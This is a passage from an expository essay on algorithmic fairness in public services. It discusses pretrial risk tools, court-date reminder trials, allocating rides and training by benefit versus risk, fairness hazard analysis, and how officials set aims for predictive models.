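*p* × harm of the crime > harm of the detention.

Suppose someone thinks a robbery is as bad as two months in jail. Detaining a person for one month is then justified only if that person would otherwise have had more than a 50 percent chance of committing a robbery during the month. If a robbery is only as bad as one month in jail, the detention is barely justified even if the person would have been certain to commit one.

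Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people whom courts should detain, and the COMPAS figures make this plausible. About three-quarters of defendants with high scores were arrested again, but that figure includes arrests for any new offence over two years. The chance of a serious crime in the few weeks before a trial is far smaller.

If they are right, a simulation that keeps the number of people in jail constant starts with far too many. The version that cuts jailing by 41.9 percent comes closer to what they recommend, but it still lets courts release only as many people as they can without raising crime above its present level.

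The survey is limited because people had to imagine jail and robbery, and many will have experienced neither. The comparison also leaves out the families and neighbours of the victim and the detainee. The finding applies to judges as well as algorithms, because a judge who detains people without a score does the same harm. It could even support a tool that a court used to release more people. But it rules out choosing a predictor before deciding the purpose of detention, because that purpose may leave the predictor with almost nobody to select.

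### Who has the authority to decide

Even if joint design produced better decisions, the designers might have no right to make them. A software company has no mandate to redistribute jobs, loans or liberty. Narayanan would leave the acceptable level of disparity to democratic politics, and wants scholars to try to change public opinion rather than guide decisions directly.

Redistribution is unpopular in the United States, and Narayanan thinks the language of fairness appeals to reformers partly because it can make redistribution look like enforcement of existing law. Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise, and that people would resist them once they recognised this. Green and Hu, who are more sympathetic to far-reaching reform, also want democratic deliberation to guide the design and adoption of algorithmic tools in important areas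 of public life as much as technical analysis does.

The objection is right that voters haven't approved developers' decisions, but this is true whether developers work alone or with others. An engineer working alone who chooses total medical cost as a label has already decided who gets a nurse. Leaving a tool unchanged also affects different groups, as Amazon's delivery areas did. Joint design at least brings in officials who answer to voters.

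A legislature could try to keep the tasks apart by voting on an acceptable disparity and giving engineers the number. But few people could say whether a five-point gap in false positive rates is acceptable. More could choose between a policy that detains 300 people with a five-point gap and one that detains 340 with a two-point gap. Engineers would have to prepare those options for someone with the authority to choose between them.

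Democratic approval alone does not make a policy fair, however. Majorities have often supported discrimination, and anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect minorities from them. Narayanan's warning about acting without public support is about strategy, and members of a group that has waited generations for equal treatment can reasonably answer that their claim never depended on a vote. Courts and constitutions limit what a majority may choose, and those limits apply to jointly designed policies too.

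### Refusing the tool

Another group of critics objects to improving the tool at all. In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argued that the main ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, more than its accuracy or bias. Contact with the criminal justice system can lead people into further crime, and a tool that only predicts crime does nothing to break that cycle. They would use machine learning to help find out what causes crime and what kinds of support prevent it. Abolitionist writers, who want to dismantle unjust institutions such as prisons rather than refine them, go further. They see unequal scores as a symptom of the institution and argue that fairer scores make it easier to defend.

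A tool adopted for one purpose can later be used for the opposite one. Selbst and colleagues describe a county that adopts a risk tool to get people out of jail, then elects a government that uses the same tool to keep them in. A tool can also divert attention. Narayanan cites Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which argues that automated tools in social services distracted people from the failure of society's approach to poverty. Narayanan adds that if the tool is already a bandage, making it fair is "a bandage for a bandage".

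Narayanan notes that many scholars assert or imply that small fixes delay larger reforms, but that this is hard to test. He considers it unclear whether fairness work makes injustice worse or merely fails to reduce it. The hiring vendors that advertise their bias audits show that companies can exploit a small fix, but not that a larger reform would have happened without it.

The cases described earlier give mixed evidence on whether technical fixes prevent larger remedies. Removing race from the kidney formula did not, since the rule restoring lost waiting time followed within six months. Amsterdam worked on Smart Check for about four years while welfare advocates were asking for help with living costs, but nobody can say whether the city would have provided that help without the tool. A proper test would compare counties that improved their risk tools with similar counties that did not,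 and count the reforms that followed. The results would still be hard to interpret, because counties that adopt such tools probably differ politically from those that refuse them.

Without such evidence, the decision depends heavily on how close the larger reform is. Suppose an improved tool would cut the harm of detention by a fifth, and campaigners expect to end the practice in ten years if nobody improves the tool. The improvement reduces total harm unless it delays the end by more than two and a half years (0.8 × 12.5 = 10). If they expect to win in two years, the improvement increases total harm if it delays the end by more than six months. Campaigners who expect to win soon therefore have more reason to refuse a small fix than those who see no prospect of reform.

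Refusing a tool also does not by itself end the practice it serves. Amsterdam kept investigating welfare applicants after it abandoned Smart Check, and a county that discards its risk score but keeps detaining people leaves judges to decide whom to detain. Refusal does the most good when it is designed jointly with a change in the practice, such as a rule that courts release everyone charged with a nonviolent offence.

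That is possible only if people can still choose to have no tool. Selbst and colleagues argue that designers should be especially reluctant to build one when people still disagree about what fairness requires, because code would fix one answer. They urge the same reluctance when the social setting is too complex to model, because an approximation could as easily make things worse as better. An agency that starts to discuss these points after signing a contract has probably lost the chance to refuse the tool, which is the option the critics prefer.

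Joint design cannot accommodate every form of refusal, because some refusals rest on a view about what the state may do. Someone who believes that the state may never jail people for crimes they have not committed will reject any combination of tool and reform that includes detention based on risk, however much it reduces the gap between groups.

### Where the system ends

A critic might accept all these replies and still find joint design impossible in practice. A defendant's risk depends on schools, housing, policing and the job market, each of which depends on other things, so designers who had to consider everything connected to a score would never finish.

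Selbst and colleagues take their answer partly from the sociologist John Law, who used the term "heterogeneous engineering" for planning the human and mechanical parts of a system together. A mobile phone needs networks, chargers, phone companies, regulators and technical standards to work. A company that designed one without knowing about data plans would fail. But nobody designs all of these at once, and Law acknowledged that the parts keep shifting. This is why Selbst and colleagues ask only that the boundary include at least one technical and one social element.

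The minimum would catch the most common mistake, which is testing a model without the people around it. But meeting it does not show that anyone has drawn the boundary well. Amsterdam's team met it by studying both its model and its caseworkers, but the team did not control the penalties that made people afraid of a wrongful investigation. A hospital could also meet it by studying its software together with the doctors who make the final decision, without ever asking whether cost was the right label.

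The interactions described earlier suggest a stricter test: a social element belongs inside the boundary if a realistic change in it would change which technical choice is best. The earlier remedy saves 6 days of jail per person when a flag means 60 days of detention, but only 1 day when it means 10. If it costs as much as the county would pay to prevent 3 days of jail per person, it is worth buying in the first case but not the second, so the length of detention belongs in the analysis. School funding may affect defendants' lives more, but it will not change the risk of anyone now awaiting trial. The team that sets this year's threshold can leave it out, say so, and set a date to refit the model once the effects of any school reform appear.

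This test also limits the work to changes that someone has the power and money to make. Its weakness is that designers have to look outside the boundary to learn what they can leave out. They can start with rough estimates and with people who know the process firsthand. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised its concerns long before the pilot produced any data, and designers could hear them without modeling the whole welfare system.

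## What practitioners do differently

Suppose a county asks its data team for a tool that predicts which defendants will miss their court dates. When someone misses one, the judge often issues a bench warrant, which allows the police to arrest that person, and some of those arrested go to jail. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 10 to 15 percent of public defender clients' scheduled court dates in Santa Clara County, California, ended in a warrant. Because clients often have several dates, nearly a third received at least one warrant in 2022.

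The team could train a model on past records and compare its errors across groups. If it accepts the case for joint design, it also has to find out why people miss court, what help the county could offer, and how judges will use the model's scores.

### Five questions, starting with whether to build

Selbst and colleagues turn their five traps into a checklist in reverse order, so a team asks whether to build anything before asking how. The questions for the court-date tool would be as follows.

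1. Is a tool the right response? The team compares it with what judges do now and with policies that would make prediction unnecessary, such as releasing most defendants by default. If the law requires a tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, the team goes on to the next question.
2. Will the tool change the problem it is meant to solve? A pilot can show whether judges follow the scores. Defendants may also stop answering a questionnaire honestly once they learn which answers count against them.
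3. Can people challenge the result? A defence lawyer needs a model that people can understand and a formal chance to tell the judge about wrong data or unusual circumstances, such as a missed date when the client was in hospital.
4. Does the tool fit this court? A model from a city with a subway may misjudge people in a county with few buses. Its developers should write down the uses they intended and its limits.
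5. Which decision has to be fair, and who else takes part in it? Here it is the judge's decision to release or detain. The team also checks that the outcome it wants to predict is the one that the court records.

A team may start building before it has settled all five points, but Selbst and colleagues want the team to publish its findings on each one as limitations of the tool.

Skipping the early questions can cause harm. Many US cities adopted the VI-SPDAT, a free questionnaire for ranking homeless people by need, after the federal housing department required them to standardise their assessments. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool never received the resources needed for use on that scale. Evaluations later found worse outcomes for some groups, and the tool's developer announced that cities should phase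 it out.

### What the county could do without a prediction

To answer the first question, the team needs evidence on the alternatives, the cheapest of which is a reminder. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 Santa Clara clients to receive either no messages or texts seven days, three days and one day before each court date. Among clients who got reminders, 9.7 percent received a warrant at their first date, compared with 12.1 percent of those who didn't. Over the whole trial, 4.8 percent of clients with reminders and 6.2 percent of those without went to jail solely because of a missed date.

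About one fewer person is jailed for every 71 who get reminders. At roughly 60 cents per case, the county spends about $43 in running costs for each person kept out of jail. The trial's margin of error allows for anything from 40 to 500 people reminded per jailing avoided.

Five earlier trials of text reminders had mixed results. In two large trials, limited to minor offences, reminders cut missed court dates by 8 and 10 percentage points. In two others, the drops of 2 and 6 points could have been due to chance, and in the smallest, people who got reminders had slightly more warrants.

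A text message does little for someone who has no transport to court or no childcare. The evidence on help with transport and childcare is weaker. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (2022) describes a randomised trial in Seattle that gave some public defender clients up to three months of free public transport. COVID-19 disrupted the trial and left it too small to settle whether free travel reduces missed court dates.

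Illinois funded four pilot sites that offer free transport, childcare and other support to people awaiting trial. *Illinois Is Helping People Awaiting Trial Get Back to Court* (Covert, 2026) reports that the DuPage County site had served 425 people by late April. About 90 percent of them had attended every court date and had not gone to jail for another offence. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. In Santa Clara, 79 percent of the clients who got no reminders also avoided a warrant throughout the trial. The DuPage staff also discovered that the courthouse already had a supervised waiting room for children, which hardly anyone seemed to know about.

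The county can send reminders to every defendant with a phone, so it doesn't need a model for that. Rides cost much more, so a model might help the county decide who gets them.

### Green's flowchart

Selbst and colleagues start from a proposed tool, while Green starts from an inequality and brings in algorithms last. The flowchart has three steps.

The team first asks whether differences between groups in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, Green accepts that ordinary fairness metrics are enough. For missed court dates, both answers are probably yes in many counties. People without a car or paid time off are more likely to miss court, and they can then lose their jobs if they are jailed. The team can check by asking people why they missed court and comparing the reasons across groups.

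Next, it lists reforms. To help people get to court, the county could provide rides and childcare or hold hearings closer to where they live. Judges could also stop jailing people for a first missed date.

The team waits until this point to ask whether an algorithm would make any of these reforms work better. A model could help plan bus routes or choose who gets a ride. The county may end up with much the same data and software it first planned, but a high score would now lead to an offer of transport instead of a recommendation to detain. Wrongly low scores would then do the most harm, because people who needed a ride would not be offered one.

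Green wants government officials to make these choices with the affected communities, and also wants computer science courses to include work with agencies and advocacy groups. Under this approach, a team that calls its tool fair also has to explain how the tool would reduce the inequality the team diagnosed.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

A model that predicts missed court dates may not identify the people a ride would help. A person's risk is their chance of missing court without a ride, while the benefit of a ride is how much it would lower that chance. Liu and colleagues argue that many agencies use risk when their aim calls for benefit.

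Suppose the county can offer 100 rides to 1,000 defendants, who fall into four invented types.

| Type of defendant | Number | Chance of missing court without a ride | Chance with a ride | Missed dates that 100 rides would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stable housing | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Far from court, no car | 100 | 40% | 15% | 25 |
| Near court, forgetful | 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 700 | 5% | 4% | 1 |

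The county would prevent 25 missed dates by giving the rides to the people who would benefit most, but only 5 by giving them to the people at highest risk. Predicting risk more accurately would not close that gap.

Some programmes have selected people by predicted risk rather than by how much the intervention would help them. Liu and colleagues describe a US scheme that required unemployed people to attend training if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. The model predicted better than earlier ones, but a person's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the training helped. In Cook County, Illinois, a scoring guide recommended supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring, for defendants above a risk threshold. The researchers estimated that monitoring reduced missed court dates more for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic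 ones. Choosing defendants by expected benefit would therefore have changed the racial mix of those monitored, but Liu and colleagues caution that their analysis is too limited to recommend a policy.

An agency may still have good reasons to assign help by risk. It may believe that the people in the worst position deserve help first, even if others would gain more. Risk is also enough if the help works for nearly everyone who needs it. And benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without a ride. The surest way to estimate it is to assign some rides at random, which is easier to defend when there are too few for everyone.

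Past records can also mislead a team about risk. If half of the people who live far away got rides while the county collected its data, the model will estimate that about 27.5 percent of the whole group miss court. That estimate is too low if the rides stop and too high if everyone in the group gets one. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's term "zombie predictions" for scores that overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms.

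### Equal spending and court attendance

Choosing who gets help by how much they would benefit can raise a question of fairness. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) simulated a programme of rides to court using 22,283 Santa Clara cases. Vietnamese clients tended to live farther from the courthouse than white clients, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $80,000, the policy that produced the most court appearances would have spent $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The simulation assumed that everyone given a ride would attend, so it cannot show how well such a programme would work.

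Dividing a ride budget equally between groups can prevent fewer missed court dates than spending it where rides are cheapest. Suppose a ride costs $20 for people who live nearby and $40 for people who live far away. Everyone has a 40 percent chance of missing court without a ride, and everyone with a ride attends. If the county spends $400 on the nearer group alone, it buys 20 rides and prevents 8 missed court dates. If it splits the money equally, it buys 15 rides and prevents 6. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for a programme that offers rides to equal shares of Black and white clients.

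In *Learning to Be Fair*, officials state how much weight they give to attendance and to equal spending, and the method then searches for the policy that best fits those weights. An engineer could not choose the weights from the data.

### How the technical and social choices affect each other

Once the county has decided to offer help, the team still has to choose a label, a threshold and a way to monitor errors. Each choice depends on the services available.

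| Technical choice | How it affects the help | How the help affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Predicting jail after a missed date, instead of the missed date itself, directs more rides to people whom the police stop often | If defendants can appeal a missed date, the label should leave out the absences that the court excuses |
| Threshold | A low cut-off selects more people than the county can drive | Cheaper transport justifies a lower cut-off |
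| Error monitoring | Checks by language or district can show who is not receiving messages or rides | Childcare lowers parents' risk, so the old scores will overrate them |

The choice of label matters because the police rarely go looking for people with bench warrants, and most of those they arrest were stopped for another reason, such as a traffic violation. Only half of the Santa Clara clients who received warrants between 2019 and 2021 went to jail within two years of the missed court date. A county might choose to prioritise people who are likely to meet the police, since a ride to court does more to keep them out of jail. But it should do so openly, because heavier policing of a neighbourhood would then raise its residents' scores.

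The threshold depends on the price of the help. Suppose the county would pay $200 to prevent one missed date. A 60-cent reminder is worth sending if it lowers a person's chance of missing court by at least 0.3 percentage points, but a $40 ride has to lower it by at least 20 points. Of the four types of defendant above, only those who live far away would qualify for the ride. If the bus company sold the county $5 day passes that worked as well as the rides, the required reduction would fall to 2.5 points, and people without stable housing would qualify too.

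### Fairness Hazard Analysis

A team can overlook problems that arise outside the model. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapt a method that safety engineers use to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. It has four steps:

1. Map the process, including its people, software, decisions and exceptions.
2. Look at each step for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unfair treatment.
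3. Rate each hazard's impact, from none to critical, and its likelihood, from rare to systemic, and combine the two into a level of risk.
4. Plan a change to the process that would prevent, detect or make up for each hazard.

For the court-date tool, one hazard is a wrong phone number. In the Santa Clara trial, 57 of the 2,898 clients assigned to reminders opted out by replying that the messages had reached the wrong person. The impact could be high, because a missed message can lead to jail, and the likelihood is at least "possible". That combination is medium-high risk in the method's matrix. A clerk could reduce it by confirming the number at every hearing. Another hazard is that some defendants have no mobile phone. The trial excluded them, so its results don't show how to reach them.

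Broccia and colleagues first presented the method to two focus groups of six academics, then applied it to hiring at a European manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a Swiss university school with about 150. Two researchers analysed each process independently, then compared their findings. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school, including job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate, tired reviewers, and senior committee members who dominated the discussion. Only 4 of the 29 involved AI. In each organisation, 8 of the hazards were found by only one of the two researchers, so a person working alone is likely to miss some.

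Staff at both organisations thought most of the hazards were realistic and most of the proposed changes useful, but they also corrected the analysis. At the school, a manager pointed out that someone was already responsible for overseeing the hiring of professors. The manufacturer's representative agreed that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. The school's staff also raised informal personnel cases that were missing from the map of the process.

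These are tests of whether people find the method usable and relevant. Neither organisation put the changes into practice as part of the study, so nobody knows whether they would make hiring fairer. Three human resources specialists gave the feedback, and no job applicants took part.

### Fairness as continuous management

A hazard analysis goes out of date when the county adds a bus route or changes its reminder messages. Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness (FAIR), a design theory published in *MIS Quarterly*, therefore treats fairness as something an organisation manages continuously, much as it manages cybersecurity. Jing Tian, one of the researchers behind the theory, explains it in an interview with Livingston (2026) in *Q&A*, published by Penn State.

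FAIR divides a system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. At each layer, AI agents watch for disparities between groups, and human experts judge which ones need attention. The agents then propose and test changes, and humans weigh the trade-offs before approving any changes. A central group sets minimum standards for the whole organisation, while the team behind each tool adapts them. Tools with higher stakes get more human oversight, so a court would review changes more closely than an online shop would.

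The three layers end at the decision. Unless a county also records what happens afterward, it could miss a rise in the number of people judges jail after a missed court date.

Constant monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10 percent of the people who do attend court. In a group of 20 such people, chance alone will produce four or more wrong flags, at least twice the normal rate, about 13 percent of the time. A team that checks 20 groups of this size can expect two or three false alarms every month. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends using statistical tests that account for group size and reporting the smallest disparity the data could reveal. For very small groups, the team may learn more by talking to the people in them.

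The evidence for all these procedures is much weaker than the evidence for reminders. Selbst et al. and Green illustrate their procedures with pretrial detention but do not test them. Tian describes FAIR without reporting results from an organisation that has used it. Fairness Hazard Analysis has passed a small usability test. The randomised trials show that reminders can work, but they did not test any method a team might use to decide to send them.

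### What gets in the way

Lack of time is a common obstacle. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports interviews with people who build recommender systems, which choose what to show users, at big technology companies. All of them spent 10 percent or less of their time on fairness, or at most four hours of a 40-hour week. Earlier interview studies found the same shortage. The interviewees also struggled to communicate with fairness teams, but described their exchanges with legal teams as clear and productive. Fairness Hazard Analysis required only about two and a half to four hours of meetings with each organisation's staff, but researchers who already knew the method did the analysis for them.

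Many teams also lack the data to compare groups. In the practitioner survey *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), 49 percent of respondents cited a lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a challenge, and 54 percent cited a lack of clear guidelines. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports similar complaints from interviews. One participant could see only about 40 percent of the data from organisations such as banks, and others said nobody had given them a clear definition of fairness or a metric for it.

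A county that buys its tool can do less. Liu and colleagues warn that vendors usually measure performance on a different population from the buyer's. When outside researchers tested a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. A county can run a similar test by scoring last year's cases and comparing the scores with what happened. It should also compare the tool with a simple rule, such as counting a person's earlier missed dates, because simple methods often predict social outcomes about as well as complex ones and cost less to run.

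Lack of authority is harder to fix from inside a data team. The team can replace a label, but it can't buy bus passes or stop judges from jailing people who miss court. Amsterdam's data scientists were in the same position with Smart Check. The county's team can still show its managers that the same 100 rides could prevent either 5 missed dates or 25, and tell them who would have to approve the better plan.

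## What managers, agencies and lawmakers have to decide together

The county managers who receive the data team's plan for court rides have to divide the money between software and bus passes, a choice no engineer can make for them. Officials above them decide whom the programme is meant to help, and lawmakers decide what an agency must check before it uses a tool. Each of these decisions can change which model is worth building.

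### A better model or more places

Suppose a job-training service has 1,000 places, and the worst-off are the 1,000 registrants who would otherwise stay unemployed the longest. The service gives its places to the people a model scores highest, and reaches 400 of the worst-off. A better model would reach 450. If the service instead added 200 places, only 30 percent of them, or 60, would go to the worst-off, because the people with the highest scores already have places. The total would then be 460.

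| | Places | Worst-off people reached | Other people served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Better model | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
| 200 more places | 1,200 | 460 | 740 |
| Both | 1,200 | 516 | 684 |

The last row assumes that the better model would also direct slightly more of the new places to the worst-off, bringing their share to 33 percent. Buying both the model and the places then reaches 116 more people, compared with 110 if the separate gains are added together. The difference is small, so the service could estimate the two gains separately. It still has to choose between the model and the places if it can afford only one.

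Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, introduced a quantity for this choice, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from expanding access ÷ gain from improving prediction.

In the example, the new places reach 60 additional worst-off people and the model reaches 50, a ratio of 1.2. The service should add places if they cost less than 1.2 times as much as the model, and buy the model if they cost more. Suppose the model costs $100,000, or $2,000 for each additional worst-off person reached. At $500 each, the new places also cost $100,000 in total, which is $1,667 per person reached. At $1,000 each, they cost $3,333 per person reached, and the model is the better purchase.

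The accounting period can reverse the result, because the service has to pay for training places every year but may pay for the model only once. If it then uses the model for four years, the model costs $25,000 a year, or $500 per additional person, before any upkeep.

Perdomo calculated the ratio for a planner who wants the largest total benefit. If the benefits of help follow a bell curve, the ratio is

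γ ÷ α,

where γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that the model explains, and α is the share of people the programme can help. A model that explains 4 percent of the variation has a γ of 0.2. If the programme can help 5 percent of people, the ratio is 4. When places are this scarce, the next people in line would also gain a great deal, so letting them in does more good than ordering the line more precisely. The ratio is almost always higher when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone finds a job.

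Perdomo limits these results to cases where the help benefits most recipients and planners know their costs. The results would apply to rides, training or extra nursing, but not to pretrial detention, where expanding access would mean jailing more people.

The ratio also doesn't account for which groups people belong to. Suppose the 200 new places would reach 50 more native-born people and 10 more migrants, while the better model would reach 20 more native-born people and 30 more migrants. A manager who wants to narrow a gap between the groups might buy the model even though it reaches fewer people in total.

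### Long-term unemployment in Germany

Under German law, people are long-term unemployed once they have been out of work for more than a year. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used official records to predict how long new jobseekers would stay unemployed. The data covered 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, about 15 percent of which lasted over a year. Their model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long unemployment lasted, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

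The measure of success was the share of the worst-off, here the long-term unemployed, whom an employment office would select for support. An office that could select 10 percent of jobseekers would reach 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and one that could select 25 percent would reach 56 percent. If an office had just enough capacity for the 15 percent of jobseekers who are at risk, it would have to select about another 25 percent of all jobseekers to reach three-quarters of the at-risk group, because the model ranks many at-risk people further down the list.

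Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared raising capacity by 10 percentage points with raising the explained variation by 10 points. For an office that selected people at random, better prediction helped more once the office could select at least a tenth of jobseekers. For an office already using the trained model, extra capacity helped more over a much wider range of capacity levels. They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because it helps most when an office knows almost nothing about who is at risk, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough places.

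A simple model may therefore be good enough. The researchers also built a decision tree, a series of questions that sorts jobseekers into groups. It was four questions deep and fitted on one sheet of paper. It explained 5 percent less of the variation than the complex model and reached 1 to 8 percent fewer of the worst-off. In the invented training service, 8 percent would be 32 people. At 30 percent accuracy, about 107 extra places would make up for that loss.

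Caseworkers can explain such a tree to the people it sorts, which can also save money because explanations and appeals take staff time. Narayanan describes a repeated pattern in which vendors sell a tool on the promise of full automation and, when errors appear, point to fine print that says a human must always make the final decision. A manager who cut staff because of the promise may have nobody left to review the decisions.

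The German study simulated better predictions by shrinking every error by the same proportion, but real improvements are less even. A new source of data might help an office find older workers but not recent migrants, so managers would need to know which groups' prediction errors a proposed purchase would reduce.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

In 2012, Wisconsin began giving schools a score for each middle-school student that estimated the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The state hoped to raise graduation rates and narrow one of the country's largest racial gaps in graduation. In the 2019–2020 school year, 94 percent of white students but only 75 percent of Black students graduated on time. By 2015, over half of US public schools had some kind of early warning system.

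Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated nearly a decade of scores. The predictions were good, with about 97 percent of students labelled low-risk graduating on time, compared with 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. To find out whether the labels helped students, the researchers compared those just above and just below a cut-off between risk categories, much as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. They estimated that a higher-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the margin of error ran from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so the label may have had no effect.

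One possible reason is that schools lacked the guidance or money to act on the scores. The state recommended that schools consider high-risk students first. But according to Liu and colleagues, it did not prescribe how to respond to a score, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Without those records, the state could not tell whether the help failed or students never received any.

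Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether the state needed a score for each student. Students in the same school had fairly similar chances of graduating whatever their race, sex or test results, and five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. They showed that choosing students for help by the characteristics of their school and district would raise graduation rates as much as choosing them by individual score. It would also be cheaper, and parents would find it easier to understand why a struggling school got more counsellors than why one child got a score of 62.

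That conclusion assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly helped the few students at the highest risk, individual scores would be more useful. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying the result to places as different from Wisconsin as New York City.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), a study of St. Louis, reached the opposite conclusion about individual targeting. It compared two ways for canvassers to offer help to tenants at risk of eviction, either visiting everyone in an area or using predictions to choose properties. Prediction led them to more of the properties at risk, even though the city is highly segregated. Managers therefore can't choose to target whole areas just because a city is segregated. They have to check how much risk varies within each area.

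The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told school districts in a letter that it was pausing its early warning systems and that the data would be unavailable from 12 October 2023. It wanted to explore tools that would better serve staff and students.

### A different aim, a different budget

Even when managers know their costs and how well their model predicts, they can't choose between collecting more data and adding places to a programme until someone has defined success. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated cash-transfer programme, based on a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. The programme has to interview a household before it can estimate how poor that household is. Each interview costs about $13, and each transfer is $100. The simulation started from a programme that had interviewed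 20 percent of households and paid 5 percent.

The researchers first defined success as the number of households below the poverty line that received money. By that measure, a few more transfers did far more good than a few more interviews, but they cost about eight times as much per household. Extra money would have done about as much good spent on either, so the programme was already dividing its budget well. With a larger budget, it should have expanded both together.

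They then used a measure on which money does more good the poorer the recipient is. If a household spends *w* dollars a year and receives *b*, its gain is

½ × [1/*w*² − 1/(*w* + *b*)²].

A transfer of $100 to a household that spends $500 a year produces about seven times as much benefit as the same transfer to a household that spends $1,000. Both households could be below the poverty line, and the first measure would count them equally. Finding the very poorest matters much more under the second measure, so by that measure the same programme should have spent much of its initial budget on interviews.

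The best payment size also depends on the other choices. With data coverage fixed at 20 percent, the best plan at low budgets was to give larger sums to fewer people. At higher budgets it switched abruptly to smaller sums for many. When the researchers let the payment size, the number of recipients and the data coverage vary together, the abrupt switch disappeared. A ministry that fixed the payment first and asked its analysts to work around it could therefore end up with a worse programme than one that considered all three together.

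Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also analyzed a newer set of German unemployment records. Nearly all the information useful for identifying people at risk came from their past contact with the employment agency. An agency with those records would gain little by linking other government databases, and could spend the money on caseworkers instead.

### Aims that officials settle case by case

Government officials seldom write down an aim as precise as the formula for household benefit. Narayanan uses a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, to explain why the textbook picture of policymaking misleads people who design algorithms. In that picture, officials first agree on their values, then choose the policy that serves those values best.

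Lindblom argued that officials compare a few concrete policies that balance their values slightly differently. They discover how much they value speed against accuracy, or lower taxes against better schools, by noticing which policy they prefer. Ranking values in advance would not help much, because someone who puts safety ahead of freedom in one decision may reverse the order when safety requires giving up more freedom. In practice, officials treat a policy as good if they agree on it, even for different reasons.

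More recent research suggests that US social services still work in much the same way. Narayanan reports that Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang (2022) studied what they call categorical prioritisation, in which an agency gives priority to people in named categories. For example, a housing office might put families with young children ahead of single adults. The categories reflect judgements about who deserves help or needs it most, but nobody has to state those judgements separately.

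A predictive model needs them stated, because it needs a label. Suppose the training service has one place left and three applicants, with these invented estimates:

| Applicant | Expected time without work | Benefit payments that training would save | Extra earnings from training over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker, 58 | 18 months | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Parent of two, 34 | 10 months | $6,000 | $15,000 |
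| School leaver, 19 | 6 months | $1,000 | $40,000 |

Three officials might agree to put parents first. One is thinking of the children, another wants to save public money, and the third believes that parents have the least time to look for work. They can agree without settling which reason is right, but an engineer who builds a model has to choose a column. The first column selects the warehouse worker, the second the parent and the third the school leaver, and no column measures what happens to the children.

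The "algorithmic bureaucracies" that Narayanan wants researchers to study are in this position. Having to state the aim can help, since people outside the office can argue with a published aim more easily than with an unstated one. But it can also break up a useful compromise. The three officials agreed on whom to help, and requiring them to agree first on why could leave them with no policy.

Vaccination against COVID-19 raised the same problem on a larger scale. Narayanan cites a study which argued that, while doses were scarce, giving them to the most socially active people would save far more lives than giving them to the oldest. A model built only to save lives might have recommended that. Many people would object that society has a duty to protect the frail, or that such a policy would reward people for taking risks. Narayanan and his colleagues think the policy the United States adopted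 accommodated several such values notably well.

### Who should state the aim

If nobody states an aim, the most persistent person may get their way, or the choice may fall to engineers, who have no authority to make it in a public agency. Officials who answer to the public for the programme should choose the aim.

Asking those officials for a formula at the first meeting would probably fail for the reasons Lindblom gave. Narayanan suggests that officials may have to work out their goals while the engineers build and test the model, so they can see what each goal would mean in practice. The training service could build three rough models, one for each column of the table, and show officials the first 100 people each would select. Officials who had chosen "savings" might change their minds when they saw how few older workers were on the list. People who use the service could review the same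 lists and point out factors missing from all three models, such as whether an applicant has childcare during the course.

According to Narayanan, a good process must produce goals that programmers can build into a system, that reflect a considered compromise between the people affected, and that the public can understand. He also recommends combining categories with scores. The training service could reserve a third of its places for parents and use a model only to choose which parents get them. Officials could keep the compromise they had already reached, while engineers worked on a narrower question.

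A published aim also makes it easier to notice when social conditions have changed. If the government cuts unemployment benefits, training will save less public money per person, and a model that predicts savings will rank people differently even though their needs have not changed. Someone with authority over the aim would have to decide whether to keep it.

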